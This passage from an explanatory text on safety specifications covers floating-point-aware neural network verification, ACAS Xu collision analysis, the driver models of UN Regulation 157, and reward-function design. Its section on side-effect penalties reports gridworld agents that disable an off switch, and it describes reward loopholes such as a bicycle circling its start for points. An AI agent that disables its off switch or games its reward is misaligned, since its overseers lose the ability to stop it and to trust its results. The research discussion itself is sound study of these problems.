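Murray proposes a repair for verifiers that use Lipschitz constants. Such a verifier computes the margin, which is the winning score minus a rival's score. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of alteration to the input, and it exceeds Lε at the original input, then no alteration of size up to ε can reduce it to zero.

This argument holds for exact arithmetic. Rounding can move a computed score by some amount however close two inputs are, so Murray keeps L for the exact network and adds two allowances for error. Let E<sub>1</sub> be a bound on the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E<sub>2</sub> a bound that holds at every altered input. The argument then has three steps:

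- The exact margin at the original input is at least the computed margin minus E<sub>1</sub>.
- The exact margin at the altered input is lower than that by at most Lε.
- The computed margin at the altered input is lower again by at most E<sub>2</sub>.

The network is robust at that input if the computed margin minus Lε, E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> is above zero for every rival class. Suppose the computed margin is 1.00 and Lε is 0.90. Error bounds of 0.04 and 0.05 leave 0.01, so the verifier can certify the input as robust. Error bounds of 0.06 each leave −0.02, so the verifier can't certify it.

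The bounds on rounding error hold whatever order the computer uses to add up the products, so within its assumptions the repair gives a model-independent verdict across all those orders. It assumes a known number format, rounding to the nearest representable number, and a fairly simple type of network. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

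The drawback is that fewer inputs pass. The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray's verifier could certify as robust. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how much the single-precision results differed, which allows smaller error bounds.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic | Rounding, worst-case bounds | Rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
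| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is small for most datasets. It is heavy on CIFAR-10 because the inputs are large compared with the alterations being tested, which makes the allowance for rounding large compared with Lε. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters. When an input is no longer verified as safe, its verdict becomes "undecided" rather than "unsafe", because the verifier can no longer rule out a change in the network's answer.

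The number format matters more than the method. In double precision, the allowance does not reduce the number of inputs declared robust on any of these datasets. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, Murray's verifier could not declare any input robust.

### A collision-avoidance network in flight

ACAS Xu is a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It uses an intruder's distance, direction and speed to decide whether to report "clear of conflict" or advise a left or right turn, which can be weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second). The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes. They are part of an early prototype, so verdicts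 on their safety do not apply to equipment in service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) likewise describes two related sets of open-source networks, HCAS and VCAS, as proofs of concept.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Under property 3, "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, so the network has to advise a turn. They proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies, and did the same for property 4, which covers a slower aircraft ahead that is flying away.

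Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers found violations in 35 networks but judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory. In effect, they decided that the formula was stricter than the actual requirement.

Researchers still use property 2 as a benchmark, but they don't always define it the same way. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes it as requiring that "clear of conflict" not be the *best* advisory. That is the advice one would want for a distant, slow intruder, so under this description the desired behaviour is a violation.

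Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision by a network. They leave out how the aircraft moves after a turn command and what the network advises a second later. Katz and colleagues mention verifying that the advice prevents collisions as future work.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with equations for the flight of both aircraft. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They favoured the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory instantly and exactly.

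Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system switches on. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state of the aircraft to a grid before passing it to the network. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it without the rounding to see whether the original networks also failed.

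The first unsafe encounters usually turned up in less than a minute, and they were unsafe for the original networks too. In one, a slow drone turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but is hit anyway. In another, more troubling encounter, the drone is already moving out of the path of an intruder coming up behind it, and the system steers it back into that path.

| Formal model | What must hold | Verdict |
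|---|---|---|
| Network alone (property 3) | an order to turn when an intruder is close ahead and approaching | safe |
| Network in flight, all speeds | no approach within 500 feet at the same height | unsafe |
| Network in flight, inputs rounded to a grid, drone at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second | no approach within 500 feet at the same height, checked once a second | safe |

The first two verdicts are compatible, because a network can order a turn every time and still order it too late or in the wrong direction. The model that contains the aircraft is clearly more faithful to the requirement that "the system must prevent collisions", because that requirement concerns aircraft. The proof about the network alone is useful for finding errors, but it does not show that the system is safe.

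The network is also unsafe in many other models of the surroundings. A more realistic model would add intruders that manoeuvre but still include those that fly straight, so the same collisions would occur. Checking the distance continuously instead of once a second would not remove them either.

The safe verdict for fast drones is much more fragile. When Bak and Tran lowered the drone's speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet a second, they found a collision at 964.1 feet a second. The proof also covers only the version with rounded inputs, so, as they point out, it does not show that the original networks are safe. The once-a-second check is another weakness, as it was for the corridor robot. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet a second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The forbidden zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass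 through it unrecorded. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

The worst-case model and a statistical one have a stronger claim to being equally faithful. Engineers originally evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran ran simulations of the same size under their own ideal assumptions, drawing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 encounters in 1.5 million were unsafe, or roughly one in 88,000. Most involved a very slow drone and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07.

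"The system must prevent collisions" can mean that it must make collisions rarer or that it must never let one happen. An aviation authority that wants fewer accidents overall could accept a system that prevents thousands of collisions and causes one. A pilot whom the system steers into another aircraft's path has reason to want the stricter reading. Bak and Tran favour it too, arguing that a good average can hide collisions the system caused. This objection is serious, but it does not show that the statistical reading misunderstands the requirement.

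Proofs about networks alone remain common, partly because of the limits of existing tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still lists ACAS Xu among its regular benchmarks. Kessler and colleagues ran into the same limits with their glider. They wanted to prove that, from any starting state, it would eventually come within a small distance of a target line and stay there for as long as it flew. The tool that could analyse the network could not handle the equations of flight, and the one that could handle them worked only over a limited time. They therefore obtained some results about the controller in isolation and others about short stretches of flight, which even together do not prove that the glider stays near the line.

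## Do models of a careful driver agree on which crashes are preventable?

No car can avoid every crash, because another driver may swerve in front of it too late for anyone to stop. A regulator therefore has to decide which crashes an automated car should have prevented, and one way is to compare the car with a good human driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

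The regulation sets exact conditions for a few situations. In all others, the system must keep risks at least as low as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex offers two mathematical models of this driver for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead pulls out and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. An engineer simulates the situation with one of the models controlling the car. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too. A model that avoids more crashes therefore sets a stricter requirement.

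### Two simulated drivers

Both models can only brake, not steer. When a slower car cuts in, model 1 works as follows:

- It ignores the other car as long as that car's centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its own lane, since drivers normally wander that much.
- Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. This is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing.
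- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of yes and no, so the simulated driver can brake gently when the danger is slight.

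Model 2 starts with the sideways movement. It calculates when the other car would reach the side of the driver's car, and sees no risk if the driver would by then be completely past with 0.1 seconds to spare. Otherwise it computes two danger scores:

- The proactive score allows for the other car braking at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the driver could still stop behind that car by braking at a comfortable 4 m/s² with room to spare, and 1 if even 6 m/s² would leave less than two metres.
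- The critical score assumes that the other car keeps its speed. It is 0 if 4 m/s² is enough to slow down to that speed in time, and 1 if 6 m/s² is not.

If only the proactive score is above 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by the score. If the critical score is above 0, the driver brakes harder as that score rises, from 4 up to 6 m/s². Either way, the driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after the model detects the risk.

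### A binding rule and a safe distance

The regulation also has a binding rule for cut-ins that involves no human driver. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a machine that takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 0.35v during the reaction and by v²/(2 · 6) during the braking. The machine avoids the crash if the initial gap is larger than the sum of the two, and dividing both sides of this inequality by v gives the rule.

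The system measures the time to collision when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye developed, is not part of the regulation, but Mattas and colleagues include it in their comparison. It starts from the idea that a car cannot guarantee that it will never be in a crash, but can guarantee that it will not cause one. To do so, it must keep at least this distance from the car ahead:

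d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case. The car accelerates at a for a response time ρ, which gives the first two terms, and then brakes at only b, which gives the third. The last term is the distance the car ahead covers while braking as hard as it can, at B. A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. The situation is dangerous only if the gap ahead and the sideways gap are both shorter than their safe distances, and the car must then brake at b or harder after the response time.

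Mattas and colleagues set ρ to 0.75 seconds, a to 3 m/s², and both b and B to 6 m/s². For a car travelling at 20 m/s behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the safe distance is 15 + 0.8 + 41.3 − 8.3 ≈ 49 m.

### One cut-in

In a constructed example, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A slower car is 22 m ahead in the next lane, travelling at 10 m/s. Each car is in the middle of its lane, and the sideways gap between them is 1.6 m, with the lane marking halfway across it. The slower car then moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s into the faster car's path. If nobody brakes, the cars collide after 2.2 seconds.

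| Model | Decisive moment | Gap at that moment | Gap needed | Preventable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | brakes at 1.53 s | 6.8 m | 9.5 m | no |
| Time-to-collision rule | wheel 0.3 m over the marking at 1.10 s | 11.0 m | 11.8 m | no |
| Model 2 | brakes at 0.75 s | 14.5 m | 14.1 m at most | yes |
| RSS | brakes at 0.75 s | 14.5 m | 10.6 m | yes |

Model 1 brakes hardest, but it starts too late. The slower car needs 0.375 seconds to leave the wandering zone, and the driver then takes 1.15 seconds to recognize the danger and react. Model 2 and RSS detect the danger as soon as the slower car starts to move over. Model 2's critical score rises as the gap closes, which makes it brake harder, so it needs less room than the 14.1 m calculated with its braking capped at 4 m/s².

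The initial gap determines how much the disagreement matters. At 25 m, the crash is preventable under all four models. At 24 m, model 1 crashes, but the binding rule applies, so a manufacturer can't use model 1 to excuse the crash. At 22 m, the rule no longer applies, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to rely on the sentence about the careful driver, and its two models disagree on whether the crash is preventable.

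Other parts of the regulation don't clearly settle the matter. One sentence requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Taken literally, this makes the system's own abilities the standard, and according to the annex, a system may prevent some crashes that a human could not. The human standard also varies. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven car, but elsewhere it requires evidence that the system adds no risk compared with manually driven vehicles, without specifying how well people drive them.

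### Thousands of simulated encounters

Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins at many speeds, distances and sideways speeds. Model 1 and the time-to-collision rule gave similar results. Both classified as unpreventable many crashes that RSS and the fuzzy model avoided, especially when the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly. RSS needed slightly less room than the fuzzy model because it brakes fully from the start.

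But early braking can cause a crash. When the other car started only a little way ahead and drifted over very slowly, a driver who kept going would have passed it before their paths met. Under RSS, the driver braked, stayed behind long enough for the paths to cross, and collided. No other model led to a crash in these cases. Neither RSS nor model 1 is therefore stronger, since each avoids crashes that the other does not.

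The comparison may make model 1 look slower than the regulation's version. In the regulation's 2023 text, recognizing a cut-in takes 0.4 seconds however fast the other car moves. In the version Mattas and colleagues tested, the driver waits until the car has moved a fixed 0.72 m beyond the wandering zone. The two versions coincide at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s, the fastest Mattas and colleagues simulated. At 0.2 m/s, the car takes 3.6 seconds to cover that distance. Model 1 did worst on slow cut-ins, so some of its apparent lack of foresight may come from this difference. The researchers also used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking in the fuzzy model, while the regulation uses 4.

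The researchers used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, to see whether human drivers anticipate danger. In three examples, drivers began to slow down gently before another car reached the lane marking. According to the abstract of *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the fuzzy model was the most suitable of the four on real traffic, and its developers' results led to its inclusion in the proposal to amend the regulation. However, the developers were testing their own model. Also, because highD contains no crashes, it can reveal where a model fails in situations people handled safely, but not whether a model would avoid crashes that a careful person wouldn't.

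In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) took real encounters from the same recordings and made them more dangerous. They simulated each one ten times, with the following car between 2 and 0.2 seconds behind. The table shows how many simulations ended in a collision.

| Model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Car ahead pulls out (8,190 runs) | Car ahead brakes (4,820 runs) |
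|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Model 1 | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Fuzzy model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |

In cut-ins, the fuzzy model crashed more often than the time-to-collision rule, so there must be at least 38 runs in which the rule avoided a crash and the fuzzy model did not. In the constructed example, the fuzzy model avoided the crash and the rule did not. A regulator therefore can't rank one model as stronger than the other across all cut-ins.

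The large differences in the last column need more caution. The time-to-collision rule is written for cut-ins, and de Gelder and Op den Camp extended it to the other situations. They attribute the many crashes under the rule and model 1 to the fact that both ignore the deceleration of the car ahead. But model 1 as defined in the regulation does respond to deceleration, because the driver starts to perceive the risk once the car ahead brakes at more than 5 m/s². Their simulations also include following distances much shorter than the two seconds the regulation assumes for this situation.

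Engineers usually reduce a recorded cut-in to a few numbers, such as each car's initial speed, so that they can generate and count variations. De Gelder and Op den Camp mainly studied this simplification, checking whether the simplified encounter led to the same outcome as the recorded one. Treating a lane change as instantaneous gave the driver less time to react and produced many false alarms. The regulation's simplified description of a braking car missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. The description of the traffic can therefore change whether a crash counts as preventable, even if everyone uses the same driver model. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend requiring manufacturers to justify the simplification they choose.

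### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Near-crashes test models of a careful driver better than ordinary traffic does, because someone had to act to avoid a collision. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers as they drove. In every case, the driver braked and avoided a collision.

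The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video, radar and speed data. They removed the driver's braking by holding the car at the speed it had when the braking began, and had each of the regulation's models control the car instead. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 encounters ended in a crash.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
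| Median start of braking, compared with the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | about a quarter |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three of model 1's crashes, the other car changed lanes quickly. A person can see that a fast lane change is urgent, but model 1 responds only to the car's position, and always after the same delay. Model 2 sometimes braked too early. In five encounters it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one of these the other car was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that it responds to small sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore.

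The three crashes are good evidence that model 1 is an inadmissible reading of "competent and careful" for fast cut-ins. Two-thirds of the drivers it failed to match were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was probably no safer than average, so a careful driver should do at least as well as they did. But three crashes is a small number, and some of these drivers may have been lucky. The selection also left out drivers who swerved instead of braking and cases where distraction contributed.

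The evidence against model 2 is weaker. Its early braking does not by itself show that it wrongly calls crashes preventable, since the human drivers also avoided a collision in all 38 encounters. To show that it is too strict, researchers would need crashes that a careful human could not avoid but model 2 could. Olleja and colleagues describe a possible case in which a car drifts slightly within its lane, model 2 slows down, and two seconds later the car suddenly cuts in. Model 2 has room to stop only because it reacted to a drift that did not signal the cut-in. Olleja and colleagues therefore want such models tested on real crashes as well as near-crashes.

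A dangerous system can pass if the benchmark driver reacts too slowly. If the benchmark driver is too cautious, a system can fail even though it is as good as a careful human, which is all the regulation requires.

### Thirty-three measures of danger

Engineers have many other formulas for judging whether a car drives safely. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, examined 33 metrics published since 1967, in 51 variants with different settings. The study applied these to one car following another, in the highD recordings and in staged closed-track tests that included collisions.

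Some metrics classify each moment as safe or unsafe. The researchers measured agreement between two of these as the share of moments that both put in the same class. Other metrics give a number, which may be in seconds, metres or m/s², so the values can't be compared directly. For these, the researchers took pairs of moments and noted whether each metric rated the first as safer than the second, equally safe or riskier. Agreement was the share of pairs that both metrics rated the same way. Some metrics rate whole encounters instead of moments, and the researchers compared those in the same way.

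The average agreement between two metrics was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because two metrics that ranked moments at random, with no ties, would agree half the time. Chance agreement can be much higher for yes-or-no metrics. If two such metrics each randomly labelled 90% of moments safe, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Average agreement also varied widely, from 0.516 for numerical metrics on ordinary motorway traffic to 0.924 for yes-or-no metrics in the staged tests.

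One of the low scores is a poor measure of safety. The original version of Regulation 157 allowed lane-keeping systems only up to 60 km/h, and the researchers' version of its rule labelled every moment above that speed as unsafe if there was a car ahead. Most traffic on a German motorway fits that description. Driving faster than the rule covers is not in itself dangerous, so this disagreement comes from applying the rule outside its intended scope.

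The 33 metrics measure different things rather than formalizing a single requirement. Time to collision predicts what happens if both cars carry on as they are, while RSS considers what happens if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. Jerk measures how abruptly a car changes its acceleration. Collision rate counts crashes that have already happened, and some statistical metrics estimate risk from a record of safe driving. A car can brake smoothly and still follow too closely, so a metric for smoothness and a metric for following distance can give different results and both be right. Their disagreement matters only if someone offers each as the definition of "safe".

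Metrics with similar aims can differ on which car is least safe. Among five cars in the staged tests, car 5 was unsafe most often under the fuzzy model and the Regulation 157 rule, while under all three variants of RSS it was car 7, which also had the highest collision rate. The margins were small, though, with the fuzzy model classing 30.2% of moments as unsafe for car 5 and 28.6% for car 7.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of formula. Two of the RSS variants use values that other researchers derived, by two different methods, from recordings of everyday driving. The response time is 1.924 seconds in one and 0.117 seconds in the other, and the assumed braking strengths also differ. For the car at 20 m/s behind one at 10 m/s, the first variant requires a distance of 116 m and the second 23 m. A claim that a car "satisfies RSS" therefore needs to include the settings.

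### Is it a flaw to have two models?

One can reasonably argue for keeping two models in one regulation. The binding requirement is the sentence about the careful driver, and engineers "may" take guidance from the models but don't have to. Mattas and colleagues point out that people drive differently in different conditions, so a model that always reacts the same way cannot perfectly represent a careful driver. If the regulation named a single model, that model's arbitrary details, such as the exact width of the wandering zone, would become law. A purely statistical standard would avoid such details, but manufacturers would struggle to prove a low crash rate before selling the car.

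Using two models can also show where the standard is uncertain. If a crash is preventable under both, a manufacturer can hardly argue that it was not. If the models disagree, the answer depends on assumptions about the driver, and the authority can examine the case itself. The near-crash results give this approach some support, since model 1 usually braked later than people and model 2 usually earlier. But they don't guarantee that the correct answer lies between the two models, because each did the opposite in a minority of encounters.

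The regulation's weakness is that it does not say what to do when the models disagree. Because it allows guidance from either, a manufacturer whose system crashes in the 22 m cut-in can cite model 1, and an authority that wants to refuse approval can cite model 2. The authority could remove this choice by requiring the system to avoid every crash that at least one model classifies as preventable. A system that met this requirement would pass under both models. However, the standard for most of the disputed cut-ins would then come from model 2, even where it exceeds what a careful human could do.

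The UN has continued to amend the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an adopted supplement from April 2025 restricts where lane-keeping systems may change lanes and clarifies the terms for the system's status after the engine starts. Its summary mentions no change to the driver models and no rule for choosing between them.

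## Do reward functions for the same task agree on which behaviour is safe?

Regulation 157's driver models are a standard for judging a car after it is built. Engineers can also write a standard of good driving into the car's training, as a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves by trial and error, and the reward function determines the points it receives for each step. A simple reward function for a car might give 1 point per metre travelled and subtract 100 for a collision.

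A trip's return is the sum of its points. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its score is the average return over the trips it leads to. A reward function therefore ranks all possible policies, and training searches for one near the top. Two reward functions for the same task disagree about safety if one ranks a safe policy highest and the other an unsafe one, although the rankings themselves don't label policies as safe or unsafe.

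### Differences that do not matter

Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the best policy the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified another kind in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They also proved that no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without more knowledge of the environment.

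*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal a few steps away. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal. If the designer instead bases the bonus on the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back also takes away those 3 points. A step forward and a step back then lose 2 points in total, as they did originally. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned points for riding towards the goal but lost none for riding away, and learned to circle its starting point.

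Reward functions that differ only in scale and potential rank all behaviours the same way, so a safety reviewer can ignore the difference. The corridor robot's "every part of the body" and "the nearest part of the body" reward functions are an example.

### "Without side effects"

A reward for carrying a box across a room usually leaves out the vase that stands in the way. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have tried to formalize the general requirement "do the task without side effects". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β · d(s, s′) from the task reward at each step. Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline to compare it with, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines:

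- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. To catch delayed effects, this version also compares how the two worlds would develop if the agent then stayed idle.

They combined these with three measures of deviation:

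- Unreachability: how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline.
- Relative reachability: how much harder it has become to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states.
- Attainable utility: how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of arbitrary goals has changed, averaged over the goals.

Suppose there are ten states and the agent could reach eight of them from the baseline. After an irreversible action it can reach only five of the eight, and the baseline is not one of them. If travel time doesn't count, relative reachability gives a penalty of 3/10. Unreachability gives 1, its maximum, and would also give 1 if the agent could no longer reach seven of the eight.

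Krakovna and colleagues tried the combinations in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. In the vase world, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

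With the starting state as baseline, eating the sushi counts as damage because it is irreversible, so the agent may push the dish off the belt to keep the sushi from being eaten. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In that state the vase would have broken by now, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent may therefore take the vase off the belt, collect its 50 points and put the vase back to break.

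In the table, "blocks" means the agent kept the person from eating, and "undoes" means it put the vase back. Discounted measures also depend on how long it takes to reach a state or goal.

| Measure of deviation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | neither | undoes | neither |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | neither | neither | neither |
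| Relative reachability, discounted | blocks | undoes | neither |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | blocks | neither | neither |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | blocks | undoes | neither |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | blocks | sometimes undoes | neither |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | blocks | undoes | neither |

The researchers chose the β that worked best for each penalty in each world, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and has no influence. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Unreachability failed there with every baseline, because it penalised pushing the box permanently into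 a corner no more than pushing it somewhere recoverable.

Stepwise inaction avoids both problems in the table, but it is not always the most faithful reading. Suppose a robot opens the front door to carry in the shopping. Most people would want it to undo that action afterwards by closing the door. The inaction baseline penalises leaving the door open, since it would have stayed closed without the robot. Stepwise inaction penalises the robot once for opening the door and adds no penalty for leaving it open. Whether "without side effects" calls for undoing a change depends on whether the change was the purpose of the task or only a means to it, and none of the three baselines contains that information. Krakovna and colleagues describe another difficulty. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so a car that spills its passenger's coffee does no damage beyond the baseline.

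The choice of which changes to count can also create new problems. In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end its run early. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses, but not if it counted all changes. In the vase world, counting all changes made the agent put the vase back, so no version of relative reachability with that baseline passes both tests.

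### Published rewards for driving

A reward function for driving has to combine progress, collisions, comfort, traffic law and much else into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in depth, and develops eight checks for reward functions that need no knowledge of the learning algorithm. Two test for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. The table shows the other six.

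| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The reward pays for a way of driving instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 rewards |
| The trained car exploits a loophole | no catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described the process |
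| The paper leaves out part of the task's definition | 9 of 10 papers |

Some reward functions encourage a particular way of driving, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

The risk check calculates the crash probability at which a trip scores no better on average than staying parked. Suppose staying parked earns 0 points, a completed 10 km trip earns 10, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −90. Nine completed trips and one crash then cover 95 km and average 0 points. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once per 95 km.

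Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American crash statistics. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager would be acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, since they multiplied the teenage crash rate by an estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the result. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculation leaves out discounting, which was part of training in nearly all the papers, so it describes the task as the designers defined it and not exactly what the algorithm optimized.

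Seven of the rewards thus disagree with the other two on whether to drive into a certain crash. Those seven are mistaken, since nobody who wants a safe car would prefer the crash. Reasonable designers can disagree at much lower levels of risk. American law lets sober 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, and Knox and colleagues treat these rules as rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. Two designers could choose different limits within that range and disagree about whether a car is safe when its risk falls between their limits, without either being mistaken.

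*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that developers of automated driving put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

### What people's choices leave open

Engineers can have a program infer a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one by hand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied how far unlimited data would narrow down the possible reward functions. Often several fit the data equally well, so the true one is only partially identifiable.

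Suppose someone prefers arriving safely to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 fit these preferences, but so do 1, 0 and −1,000. If a trip has a 1% risk of a crash, its expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 with the first set, which is better than staying parked, but 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 with the second, which is worse. We can't tell from the person's ranking of the three outcomes which verdict they would agree with.

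Researchers usually assume that people pick the worse of two options more often when the two are close in value. Under that assumption, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. In the standard formula, a person picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−k</sup>), where k is the difference in return multiplied by a constant for how reliably the person chooses. If that constant is 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1. A difference of 10 produces about one mistake in 22,000 choices, and a difference of 1,000 produces practically none. Unlimited data would therefore distinguish a crash penalty of 10 from one of 1,000, but no realistic survey could.

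Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if mistakes follow the assumed formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the true relationship between what people want and what they do as very complex. A more direct way to learn the size of the penalty is to ask people to choose between gambles, such as staying parked or taking a trip with a 1% risk of a crash. Perfectly consistent answers to all such questions would determine the reward up to scale and potential, at least for situations the agent can reach.

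Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examined ensure this in a fixed environment, although error-free rankings do not. If the environment changes, rewards that fit the same data can lead to different best policies.

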